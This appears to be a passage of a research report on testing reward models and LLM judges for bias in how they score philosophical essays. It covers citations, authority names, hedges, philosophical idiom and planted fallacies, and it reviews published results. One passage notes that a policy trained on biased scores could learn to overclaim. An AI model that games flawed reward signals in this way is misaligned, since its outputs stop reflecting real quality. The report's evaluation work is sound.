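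Most reward models cannot look up a reference. They can recognise works that appeared often in their training data, but they may not be able to tell an obscure real article from an invented one. The tester should therefore use several real works, some much better known than others.

### From rewarding invented citations to punishing them

In 2024 Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found that fabricated references could make LLM judges less accurate, and that human judges were susceptible too. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) included citations in CALM, a set of twelve bias tests. GPT-4-Turbo invented a book, a web address or a quotation to support an answer, and six LLM judges compared that answer with another one. The judges kept 66 to 87 percent of their original verdicts after the citation was added, compared with 86 to 93 percent when they saw exactly the same pair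 twice. The difference was large for ChatGPT, which kept 66 percent with the citation and 91 percent without it, but small for GPT-4-Turbo, which kept 85 and 86 percent.

Those percentages measure how often verdicts changed, not whether the citation helped or hurt the answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, also found that most citations in CALM's released data belonged to other questions, which made many of them irrelevant as well as invented. They generated new citations for 150 questions and attached them first to the better answer and then to the worse one.

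All five LLM judges from 2026 penalized invented citations. Adding one to the better answer reduced the share of verdicts in its favour by 32 to 39 percentage points.

| Judge | Change when the better answer has the citation (points) | Change when the worse answer has it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +6 | +12 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | −14 | −13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −32 | −36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −36 | −19 |
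| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −39 | −14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −38 | −22 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −36 | −22 |

Each figure is the change in the share of verdicts for the answer with the citation. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often when it had a citation. A judge that is less likely to choose an answer with a citation looks more accurate when the citation is in the worse answer, so a test that adds citations only to worse answers could miss the problem.

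The newer judges may have been right to penalize these answers. One invented quotation had Nelson Mandela discussing the last step in a young bird's development, and an answer with such a reference deserves some suspicion. Lukassen and colleagues used no real citations and say that only a test with real ones could show whether the judges were wrong. The proposed test would allow this comparison because it includes a version with real, relevant citations.

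A citation can also affect a judgement without changing the winner. The study included eight typed decision models, which give a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing one. On about a fifth of the prompts, adding a citation to the worse answer changed the typical model's probability by more than 0.10 but left its verdict the same. Training uses a reward model's scores, so these shifts could influence a policy even though they would not appear in a count of wins.

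### What happens with real citations

Evidence about real citations is less direct. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, all with citations. They estimated that when an answer's lead over the other in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points with human judges and by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic, a model trained to serve as a reward model. A one-standard-deviation increase in its lead in variety of sources raised the estimated chance by 1.8 points with human judges and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with four LLM judges, including Skywork-Critic.

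These correlations come from existing answers, so other differences between the answers may explain part of them, even though Hou and colleagues adjusted for length and content. Only the human judges, not the LLM judges, could open the sources. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that more citations always mean a higher score.

An experiment on factual claims suggests that citations can make models doubt true ones. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven language models true and false claims with real, invented or no citations. Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. Real citations also raised it in six of the seven models, by as much as 16 points. In the Llama, Claude and GPT models, invented citations lowered the error rate on false claims, which is consistent with these models being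 more suspicious of any claim with a citation.

In some cases, the relevance of the citations affected accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate on legal claims was 7 percent with legal citations and 36 percent with citations from other fields. The "real" citations for general-knowledge claims also came from other fields, so the experiment didn't cleanly test good references. The models were also answering factual questions rather than scoring essays, so a reward model for philosophy might react differently. That is a reason to test all four versions instead of assuming that citations help.

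### Famous and obscure names

Another test swaps a famous philosopher's name for an obscure one. The tester finds a claim that both have defended in print, so that both attributions are true, and writes "as … argues" with each name in turn, keeping the claim the same. A famous name can still add content, as the name of a principle can, because it may remind the reader of that philosopher's arguments. Choosing a claim that the famous philosopher defended only in passing reduces this problem.

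Published results are mixed. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) gave 11 models exam questions followed by a line saying that a certain kind of person favoured a particular answer. On one set of medical questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54 percent right without any endorsement. Its accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 when a board-certified physician did.

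Labels also affect judges. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that LLM judges most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, then those labelled as an ordinary human's, then those labelled as a language model's. The judges rarely mentioned the labels when explaining their verdicts, so asking a judge for its reasons would not reliably reveal this bias. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that LLM reviewers in simulated peer review gave otherwise identical papers lower quality scores when the authors came from less prestigious institutions.

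Khurana and colleagues found that other signs of status had little effect. Error rates barely depended on whether an invented article was attributed to a top journal or a minor one, or on the regional origin of the author's surname. A well-known philosopher's name indicates status more directly than an unfamiliar surname does, so it may work more like the label "expert". This is a guess, because none of these experiments swapped philosophers' names.

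### When a citation is evidence

One objection to the citation test is that a reward model should give credit for good references. The objection holds when the premise is empirical. Suppose the essay adds the premise that determinism is true and concludes that no one is morally responsible. A reliable work of physics could support the new premise, and readers who cannot assess the physics would have good reason to trust the essay more. A higher score would then not show that the model was tracking fashion.

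Citations for P2 are weaker evidence because no experiment can settle whether responsibility requires alternatives. A reference to Widerker mostly helps the reader find a defence of the claim. It also shows that a competent philosopher has defended it, which might justify raising the score slightly, although other competent philosophers have attacked it. An irrelevant citation doesn't justify raising the score, and an invented one may justify lowering it because it makes the author less trustworthy.

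None of this changes whether the argument is valid. A reference after P2 leaves the premises and conclusion unchanged, so it cannot affect whether K follows.

A little probability shows how the two kinds of support fit together. The conclusion of a valid argument is true whenever all the premises are, so it must be at least as probable as the premises taken together:

P(K) ≥ P(P1 and P2)

Suppose a reader gives P1 a probability of 0.8 and P2 a probability of 0.5, and treats them as independent. K must have a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If a convincing source raises the probability of P2 to 0.6, that minimum rises to 0.48. But if P1 loses the words "and only if", K no longer follows, and the premises no longer set a minimum for its probability. Even a reader who was certain of both premises could consistently think K was false, however many works the essay cited for them.

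A tester can reduce the ambiguity by attaching citations only to non-empirical premises. For empirical premises, the tester learns more by comparing a citation to a relevant work with a citation to an irrelevant one, since only the relevant work gives the reader any reason to believe the premise.

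## Changing hedges and philosophical school

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "perhaps" or "I would suggest", that makes a statement less forceful. Some hedges change only the tone, while others change the claim, and a reward model should treat the two differently. Rewriting an argument in the idiom of another philosophical school raises the same problem on a larger scale, because that idiom may be unable to express the original claim.

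### Hedges that soften and hedges that weaken

"I would suggest that K" is a polite way of asserting K, so the writer was wrong if K is false. "Probably K" is a weaker claim, and a writer who made it may have judged the evidence well even if K is false. A tester can therefore tell these two kinds of hedge apart by asking readers whether the writer would have been mistaken if K were false. Readers will probably disagree about "I think", so the tester should avoid it.

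Adding a softening hedge doesn't change an essay's premises, inferences or conclusion, so the score should stay the same. The score need not stay the same when the added word is "probably", because asserting K outright takes more support than asserting that K is probable. Whether "probably" improves an essay depends on how much support the essay gives for K.

Weakening hedges can also break an argument. Suppose a rewriter puts "probably" in front of P1, P2 and K. The result looks like the old argument in a modest mood, but it is invalid. K can be false only if at least one premise is false, which gives

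P(not K) ≤ P(not P1) + P(not P2)

If two premises each have a probability of 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.6, so the probability of K could be as low as 0.4. Two equally probable premises must each have a probability above 0.75 to guarantee that K is more likely than not.

Word lists help to find hedges, but they can't distinguish hedges from other uses of the same words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "could", among others, as signs of uncertainty, but in "people could have acted otherwise", "could" is about ability. A program that deleted every word on the list would change this premise to "people have acted otherwise", which is a different claim.

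Automatic ratings of tone have a similar limit. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a language model rate how assertive a statement is from 0 to 1, and compares the ratings with people's. These ratings could confirm that an edit made a sentence less forceful, but "I would suggest that K" and "probably K" might both score lower than "K". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the confidence models attach to a given hedge varies between datasets, and that models don't distinguish hedges very well. A test should therefore compare "K" with "probably K" rather than compare two similar hedges, such as "probably K" and "likely K".

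### Four versions of the conclusion

The proposed test for weakening hedges crosses strong or weak support with a confident or hedged conclusion. To avoid needing an opinion on free will, the tester states the strength of the support in the essay itself:

- With strong support, the essay takes P1 and P2 as given.
- With weak support, the essay takes P1 as given but treats P2 only as more likely true than not, because it has no answer to Frankfurt's case of Jones, who seems responsible although he had no alternative.

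The argument is valid in both essays. Given P1, K is at least as probable as P2, so the weaker essay supports "probably K". The table gives invented scores from two reward models.

| Support | Conclusion | Fit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | K | Good | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Strong | Probably K | Too cautious | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Weak | K | Too confident | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Weak | Probably K | Good | 1.4 | 2.0 |

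The quantity to compute is the advantage of confident wording when support is strong, minus its advantage when support is weak:

D = [r(strong, K) − r(strong, probably K)] − [r(weak, K) − r(weak, probably K)]

Model A lowers the score by 0.6 wherever "probably" occurs, so D = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. For Model B, D = 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7. Any fixed bonus or penalty for the word cancels out of D, and so does any fixed reward for stronger support.

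To pass, a reward model must have a positive D and score the confident version lower when support is weak. A model that preferred the confident version by 1.0 with strong support and by 0.3 with weak support would also have a D of 0.7, but would still reward overclaiming. How much lower the confident version should score when support is weak is less clear, since overclaiming may be a worse fault in philosophy than excessive caution.

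Model B could also have gotten its D just by matching hedges, giving points when a word like "probably" in the conclusion echoes "more likely" in a premise. Some of the weak essays should therefore describe the problem with P2 without hedges, for instance by saying that Frankfurt's case has not been answered.

### Judges that penalise uncertainty

The best-known measurements come from EMBER, a benchmark presented in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee et al., 2024). GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to answers, and people checked the results. In one task, five LLM judges saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct.

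The judges often rejected correct answers that expressed uncertainty. On correct answers written by GPT-4, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 95.0 percent with no added phrase, 90.1 percent with a phrase expressing confidence and 47.8 percent with a phrase expressing uncertainty. When the answers expressed uncertainty, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.7 to 73.7 percent, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly from 86.5 to 88.5 percent. Human judges were about as accurate on uncertain answers (87.0 percent) as on plain ones (87.3 percent), though they saw only 100 questions.

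In a second task, the judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3 percent of the time when neither answer was hedged, 88.3 percent when only the correct one was, and 96.2 percent when only the incorrect one was. The penalty for hedging could also change which model a judge preferred. Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger GPT model's answers to a weaker one's 58.6 percent of the time, but 22.8 percent of the time when the stronger model's answers contained hedges.

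These judges are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, as they do with invented citations. EMBER also treats every added phrase as leaving the content unchanged. That is reasonable when the judge only checks whether the candidate matches a reference answer, but philosophy has no reference answer, and adding "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" changes how much the writer claims.

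An experiment on job interviews also mixed the two kinds of hedge. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models pairs of interview answers that contained the same information, with one answer in each pair hedged with phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" and "sort of". On a five-point scale, the hedged answers averaged 2.61, about 20 percent lower than the confident ones, which averaged 3.28. Kharchenko and colleagues point out that hedging is useful in scientific writing but often looks like uncertainty in an interview. A tester should therefore tell the reward model that it is scoring philosophy.

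The effect of assertive wording also depends on how the judge reaches its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate's wording more assertive raised the probability of a verdict in its favour by at most 0.02 under one judging method and by 0.08 to 0.14 under another.

### Overconfidence in five reward models

The evidence on reward models themselves is more recent. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the leader of a public ranking, on questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". For a reward model that is competent at the task, they proposed this order:

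r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect)

Under the middle inequality, a hedged correct answer should still score higher than an unhedged incorrect one. Hedging only the correct answer often made the reward models score the incorrect one higher, and it lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall after correction | Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness |
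|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 0.07 |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 0.00 |

The last column comes from a separate test, in which Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the reward models preferred higher confidence on the questions the models got right. A perfect correlation would be 1, and the highest was 0.35.

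The four-cell test measures something very similar, with strong and weak support in place of right and wrong answers. On the mathematics questions, the four newer reward models resembled Model A. They preferred the direct version of the correct answer at least 99 percent of the time, whether or not they could pick out that answer. But on a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers, AllenAI's reward model behaved more like Model B. It preferred the direct version 84.6 percent of the time when it could pick out the correct answer and 23.5 percent when it couldn't. The same reward model can thus treat hedges sensibly in one subject and crudely in another, so good results on factual questions would not establish how it treats them in philosophy.

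Fein and colleagues corrected much of the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Before scoring each new answer, they removed the part of its activations that lay along that direction. The average penalty for hedging nearly disappeared, and accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 percent. After the correction, the reward models still tended to prefer direct answers when the answers were right, and on average preferred hedged ones when the answers were wrong.

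Nobody seems to have tried this on philosophical essays. The correction used one stock phrase in front of short answers, and a philosopher's "probably" may affect a reward model's scores differently. If a similar bias appears in essays, a policy trained on the scores could learn to drop "probably" from conclusions that need it, much as the policy trained on moral arguments moved towards "must" and "should".

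### One argument in three idioms

A school of philosophy has its own vocabulary, but it also has views about which questions make sense and what counts as settling them. The premises of the determinism argument are written in the manner of analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking departments:

> (P1) People could have acted otherwise if and only if determinism is false. (P2) No one is morally responsible unless they could have acted otherwise.

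Here is the same opening in a Kantian idiom, composed for illustration:

> We can impute a deed to a person only if that person had the power, at the moment of acting, to leave it undone. But if past states of the world necessitate every event according to laws of nature, then no one ever has that power.

And in the idiom of phenomenology, the tradition of Husserl and Merleau-Ponty, which describes experience as people live through it:

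> When I regret what I did, the deed confronts me as mine, and as one I might have left undone. As I hesitated, the other path lay open. Were I to meet my deed only as the outcome of what came before, no such openness would show itself, and I could not find myself answerable.

The Kantian version keeps P2 and the half of P1 that the proof uses, so K still follows. It drops the other half of P1, which a strict comparison of premises would count as a change.

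Kant would have objected to the conclusion. He held that natural causes determine every human action as it appears in time, but that the same person, considered apart from how things appear, is free and responsible. A Kantian may therefore reply that the question of whether determinism is true is really two questions. Kant also thought that no theoretical argument could prove freedom, but that people have grounds to regard themselves as free because they recognise moral obligations. A reward model might mark the passage down for using Kant's vocabulary to defend a view he rejected, even though the passage's reasoning is sound enough on its own terms.

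The phenomenological version loses more of the argument. P1 is about what follows if determinism is true, but the passage is about what follows if people *experience* their actions as mere outcomes. Determinism could be true without anyone experiencing life that way, so K doesn't follow. A translator could restore K by adding a claim about the causal structure of the world, but Husserl's method sets such claims aside to describe experience. The standard of proof also differs, because readers check a description against their own experience instead of looking for a counterexample to an inference.

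So this argument would probably fail a test of equivalence between its analytic and phenomenological versions. It might pass one between its analytic and Kantian versions if the analytic version also dropped the unused half of P1.

### Translating there and back

A fair test needs arguments that specialists in both schools accept as equivalent. The following procedure is a proposal, for any two schools A and B:

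1. Collect short arguments, half written by specialists in A and half by specialists in B.
2. Someone trained in both schools translates each argument into the other idiom. A different translator, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back.
3. Specialists in each school, working separately, say whether all the versions have the same premises and conclusion, whether they support the conclusion equally well, and whether a competent member of the school could have written the version in its idiom.
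4. The tester keeps only the arguments that both groups accept, and reports how many they rejected and why.
5. The tester subtracts the score of the translated version in B from that of the translated version in A, and averages the differences separately for the two starting points.

This also uses the double rewrite, but here translating an argument into numbered premises may cut examples and descriptions that translating back can't recover. If the gap depends heavily on which idiom the arguments were first written in, the translations have probably changed more than the idiom.

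Layout needs a separate control. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models and people disagreed about list formatting in only about 15 percent of pairs, much less than they did about jargon, so readers may share a preference for numbered premises. Suppose the analytic version scores 3.4 with numbered premises, while the Kantian version scores 2.6 in continuous prose and 3.1 with numbered premises. Then 0.5 of the 0.8-point gap comes from layout and 0.3 from idiom.

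A gap that survives these controls would mean that the reward model gives different scores to arguments that both schools regard as equally good. It would not show which score was right, or that the model rewards one school's doctrines. It also would not show that the model is biased against the lower-scoring idiom, because the model may just interpret that idiom less accurately. The tester can check for this, because such a model should also be worse at detecting broken inferences in that idiom.

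Finding no gap would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the arguments that can be translated between schools are the ones for which the choice of school matters least. A reward model could score them evenly and still undervalue all the phenomenology that has no analytic equivalent. A rubric can also build in such a preference. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes analytic philosophy as prizing clarity, precision and argumentative rigour. An LLM judge told to reward those qualities is applying analytic standards to every school.

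### What is known about models and traditions

No published study seems to have tested whether a reward model or LLM judge scores the same argument differently depending on its philosophical tradition. The closest evidence about schools comes from *MoReBench* (2025), which tested how well models reason within them. It gave models 150 moral scenarios and told them to reason according to one of five ethical theories. Philosophers wrote lists of points that good reasoning within each theory should cover. The models satisfied an average of 65.9 percent for Kantian ethics and 64.8 percent for utilitarianism, but 58.0 percent for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7 percent for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. *MoReBench* suggests that the first two theories may be more common in academic writing, or that training on human preferences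 may favour them.

A model that reasons less well within virtue ethics might also judge it less well, but the study didn't test this. Part of the difference could come from the LLM judge that did the marking, or from some lists being harder to satisfy.

Models' moral leanings vary too much to predict how they would score a philosophical school. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that more capable models appealed more to rules and duties in dilemmas between groups of equal size, and more to outcomes when the groups differed in size. On other philosophical questions, Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn gave several models the 2020 PhilPapers survey and found that they agreed with one another more than philosophers do, and leaned towards views common among effective altruists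 and Bayesian rationalists.

Models also exaggerate how similar the members of a field are. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, had seven models answer survey questions as 277 real philosophers would. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated ones, partly because the models gave specialists in a field overly similar answers. A reward model with the same bias might associate Kantian writing with Kant's conclusions, which would be one reason for it to undervalue the Kantian version of the argument for K.

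The closest analogue to a reward model favouring a philosophical school is one favouring the style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured this with 4,800 chatbot answers and ten language models. For each answer, they calculated the text's length-adjusted probability under a given language model and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high result means the answer is unusually typical of that model. They correlated these results with the scores from each of the five reward models.

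The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. At 0.37, typicality accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in score rankings. Unlike the bias against hedges, this bias did not reduce to a single direction that the researchers could remove.

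The results for Llama 2, a model from 2023, offer slight evidence that newer reward models favor different styles than older ones did. DeBERTa, the oldest of the reward models, gave higher scores to text typical of Llama 2's two versions, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.16. The three Skywork reward models, from 2025, gave such text lower scores, with correlations from −0.08 to −0.21. But Fein and colleagues did not hold the content of the answers constant, so the newer reward models may have given lower scores because the answers were weaker, not because the style was dated.

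## Breaking the logic of a well-written argument

A logic test keeps an essay's style but makes its argument invalid. A reward model's validity sensitivity is the average drop in the score it gives. It should be clearly above zero, because an essay is worse if its premises don't support its conclusion.

### Inserting a fallacy

The following procedure is a proposal:

1. List the premises and the conclusion.
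2. Change one link between them.
3. Check with a truth table or a logical solver that the conclusion no longer follows.
4. Write the change back into the essay, in every place where the old link appears.

The argument about determinism shows how this works:

- (P1) People could have acted otherwise if and only if determinism is false.
- (P2) No one is morally responsible unless they could have acted otherwise.
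- (K) So if determinism is true, no one is morally responsible.

The tester can break it by replacing P2 or K with one of these:

- (P2′) Anyone who could have acted otherwise is morally responsible.
- (K′) If determinism is false, people are morally responsible.

P2 makes the ability to act otherwise necessary for responsibility, while P2′ makes it sufficient. People often confuse necessary and sufficient conditions. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) includes this confusion among ten kinds of error that GPT-4o inserted into lawyers' answers to judges' questions, and people reviewed every answer.

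Each claim is about every person, so it is enough to check one arbitrary person. Determinism is true or false, the person could or couldn't have acted otherwise, and the person is or isn't responsible. P1 rules out four of the eight combinations, which leaves these:

| Determinism | Could have acted otherwise? | Responsible? | P2 | P2′ | K | K′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | Yes | False | True | False | True |
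| True | No | No | True | True | True | True |
| False | Yes | Yes | True | True | True | True |
| False | Yes | No | True | False | True | False |

A row is a counterexample if it makes the premises true and the conclusion false. P2 with K has no counterexample. The top row is a counterexample to P2′ with K, and it matches the case of Frankfurt's Jones. The bottom row is a counterexample to P2 with K′, and it matches the case of a toddler who could have refrained from hitting her brother but is too young to be responsible.

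For longer arguments, a solver can do the same search. The tester must give the solver only the premises that the essay states, because automatic reconstruction can put a missing premise back, and GAAR may do this. *ReviewScore* (2025), which extracts arguments from peer reviews, reconstructs every argument as valid, often by adding a trivially true conditional premise.

The last step is easy to get wrong. If the essay's introduction also asserts P2 and the tester changes only the third paragraph, P2 is still among the premises and K still follows. Tests with scientific papers often need the opposite approach. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) changed one statement in a paper and left the evidence against it in place so that a reviewer could find the error.

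Careful wording can keep the style almost identical. For example, "Everyone who is morally responsible could have acted otherwise" means the same as P2, and "Everyone who could have acted otherwise is morally responsible" means the same as P2′. The two sentences contain the same nine words, so they match in length, vocabulary and tone.

### Fallacies that need a reader

Reversing P2 or K produces a formal fallacy, an error in the argument's logical form. Ryu and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that snow means cold, sees that it is cold, and infers that it is snowing. The argument with P2 and K′ has the same error. A solver can't reliably detect informal fallacies, because they depend on what the words mean or on facts outside the text.

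Equivocation uses one phrase in two senses. Suppose an essay defends P1 by taking "could have acted otherwise" to mean that another action was possible given exactly the same past and laws of nature. It then defends P2 with the example of a man locked in a room, who isn't responsible for failing to save a drowning child because he couldn't have got out however much he wanted to. That example supports P2 only if the phrase has a weaker meaning, that someone could have acted otherwise if they had wanted to. Whether the argument passes the solver depends on how the translator reads the essay, because it will be valid if the translator uses one symbol for both senses and invalid if the translator uses two.

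A circular argument assumes its conclusion, so it is always valid, because K follows from K. You can't tell from logical form which arguments are circular. In the table, P2 and K are true in the same rows, so anyone who accepts P1 must accept both or neither. But the argument isn't necessarily circular, because a reader can have reasons for P2 unrelated to determinism, such as the example of the man in the locked room.

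A straw man misdescribes an opponent's view. For example, a writer might claim that compatibilists think people are responsible even for what they do under hypnosis, and then refute that view with a valid argument. A reader can see the fault only if they know what compatibilists believe.

A tester can still plant such fallacies, but specialists should confirm them without knowing which version is the original. The tester should report how often the specialists agreed and keep these results separate from validity sensitivity.

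### Why the premise or the conclusion has to change

An argument's validity depends only on its premises and conclusion, not on how it is written. So any edit that makes a valid argument invalid must change the premises or the conclusion.

A lower score after the edit may have nothing to do with logic. P2′ is less plausible than P2 because it implies that toddlers are responsible for whatever they could have avoided, so even a reward model that judged each sentence separately would lower the score.

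One partial solution is to weaken a premise instead of replacing it. Dropping "and only if" from P1 breaks the argument, but the new premise is true whenever the old one is, so it is at least as probable. Lower plausibility therefore can't justify a drop in score. The score might still drop for reasons other than the broken logic, because a reward model might wrongly rate the weaker premise as less plausible or give higher scores to the phrase "if and only if".

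### A balanced design

The following design is an illustration written for this report, not a published test. It keeps P1 fixed and pairs each version of the other premise (P2 or P2′) with each version of the conclusion (K or K′), which gives four essays. The truth table already covers all four. P2′ with K′ is valid because K′ is true in all three rows where P2′ is true. P1 needs both its "if" and "only if" halves because K follows from P2 by the "only if" half, and K′ follows from P2′ by the "if" half.

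The scores in this table are invented. Both reward models add 0.6 for P2 because it is more plausible than P2′, and 0.3 for K′ because it is more popular than K. Only the second model adds 0.5 for validity.

| Essay | Valid? | Model that ignores logic | Model that rewards validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, so K | Yes | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| P1, P2′, so K′ | Yes | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| P1, P2, so K′ | No | 2.9 | 2.9 |
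| P1, P2′, so K | No | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A tester who only replaced P2 with P2′ in the original would see the first model's score fall from 2.6 to 2.0 and might conclude that the model detects the fallacy. The same edit lowers the second model's score by 1.1, more than twice the true effect of validity. Replacing K with K′ instead lowers it by only 0.2.

The balanced estimate is the average score of the valid essays minus the average score of the invalid ones:

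V = ½[r(P2, K) + r(P2′, K′)] − ½[r(P2, K′) + r(P2′, K)]

For the model that ignores logic, V = 2.45 − 2.45 = 0. For the other model, V = 2.95 − 2.45 = 0.5, the correct answer. Each premise and each conclusion appears once among the valid essays and once among the invalid ones. If the score is the sum of separate amounts for the premise, the conclusion and validity, the premise and conclusion amounts cancel.

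The effects may not add up so neatly. What makes an essay valid here is the combination of premise and conclusion, so the design can't separate validity from anything else that depends on the combination. In the original wording, for instance, P2 and K both contain "no one is morally responsible", while P2′ and K′ are both positive. A reward model that liked repetition would favour the valid essays without following the reasoning. The tester can avoid this by using the nine-word versions of P2 and P2′ and rewording the conclusions to match:

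- (K) People are morally responsible only if determinism is false.
- (K′) People are morally responsible if determinism is false.

Familiarity can also raise V, because only one of the four combinations, P1, P2 and K, is a well-known argument. If the reward model scores that combination 0.4 higher because it is familiar, V rises by 0.2. The tester should therefore use the same pattern on less familiar subjects. For example, the fixed premise could be that an apology is sincere if and only if the speaker expects no benefit from it. The second premise would be either that every apology that deserves forgiveness is sincere, or that every sincere apology deserves forgiveness. The conclusion would be either that an apology deserves forgiveness only if the speaker expects no benefit, or that an apology deserves forgiveness if the speaker expects no benefit. If V is large for determinism and near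 zero for apologies, the large V is probably due to the familiarity of the determinism argument.

### From Sokal's hoax to a controlled experiment

In 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an article by the physicist Alan Sokal on quantum gravity. Sokal then revealed that it was a parody, filled with nonsense in a style he thought the editors would like. The hoax is a forerunner of the logic test, but it had no controls, such as a sound article in the same style or the same nonsense in plain words. We therefore can't tell why the editors accepted the article. They may have liked the style, the politics or the idea of publishing a physicist, or they may have had low standards for everything.

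In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) ran a much larger test with controls. They used 133 papers on artificial intelligence and language processing that major conferences had accepted. A language model extracted each paper's main findings, the conclusions that support them and the results that support those conclusions. It then broke one of these connections and changed the text, tables and captions to match.

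They made 391 damaged versions with three kinds of edit:

- **Findings.** The model turned a correlation into a cause, reversed a cause and its effect, or removed a condition.
- **Conclusions.** It added a claim that the experiments didn't support. After a reported gain of 5 percent, for example, one edited paper claimed "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- **Results.** It weakened or negated a result but kept the conclusion. In one table it changed a score from 0.907 to 0.807.

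Another 540 versions had control edits, which switched between active and passive sentences or American and British spelling, added small language errors, or changed the layout. Three researchers checked 92 of the damaged versions. They judged that 90 percent of the edits harmed the paper's soundness and that 79 percent changed no more than necessary. But they often disagreed about whether an edit had harmed the paper's soundness. Their agreement was only 0.20 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

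Twelve automatic reviewers then wrote reports on the original and edited papers. Most were general language models with a reviewing prompt, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and others had special training on peer reviews. Dycke and Gurevych compared each report on an edited paper with the report on its original by the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. The damaging edits did not have a significantly different effect from the control edits on any of these measures, for any of the twelve reviewers.

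To check that their method could detect a good reviewer, they simulated one that paraphrased an existing report and, if the paper was damaged, added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. This ideal reviewer showed a significant difference on all three measures. A combined measure divides the gap between damaging and control edits by the normal variation among control edits. The ideal reviewer reached 1.70 on this measure, compared with 0.13 for the best real reviewer.

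The control edits were needed because the reports varied even when only the surface of a paper had changed. In those cases, the reports on the two versions shared between 27 and 57 percent of their combined claims, depending on the reviewer. Without controls, a tester could have mistaken this variation for a reaction to the damaged argument.

The reviewers may have noticed some flaws even though the difference was not significant. The simulated reviewer mentioned every flaw, so the method might not detect a reviewer that caught only one in five. Also, most of the flaws were overclaims and mismatches with data rather than invalid deductions.

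### Newer models and planted errors

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, tested newer systems on 115 of the damaged papers and counted how often the review named the flaw. Three systems built on a model with 397 billion parameters each found between 15 and 21 percent of the flaws. ProReviewer, a much smaller model they trained to log claims and open questions as it read, found 27 percent. It logged some of the other flaws but left them out of its reviews, so a flaw's absence from a review doesn't show that the system missed it.

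Models may also miss flaws because they weren't asked to check for them. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and gave the papers to two open-weight models. With an ordinary request for a review, the models detected 12.1 percent of the errors. Adding an instruction to check claims against the rest of the paper raised this to 22.2 percent. The increase suggests that the models missed some errors because the ordinary request didn't tell them to check, though they missed most errors with either prompt. Their scores also barely distinguished weak papers from strong ones. Given only the text, both models gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 to every group of unedited papers, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances.

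Stronger models did far better in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors included reversed signs, inconsistent numbers, misreported citations and contradictions between a paper's abstract and its body. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81 percent of the errors in the machine-learning papers. Two small models trained on reviews or for error detection caught less than 3 percent.

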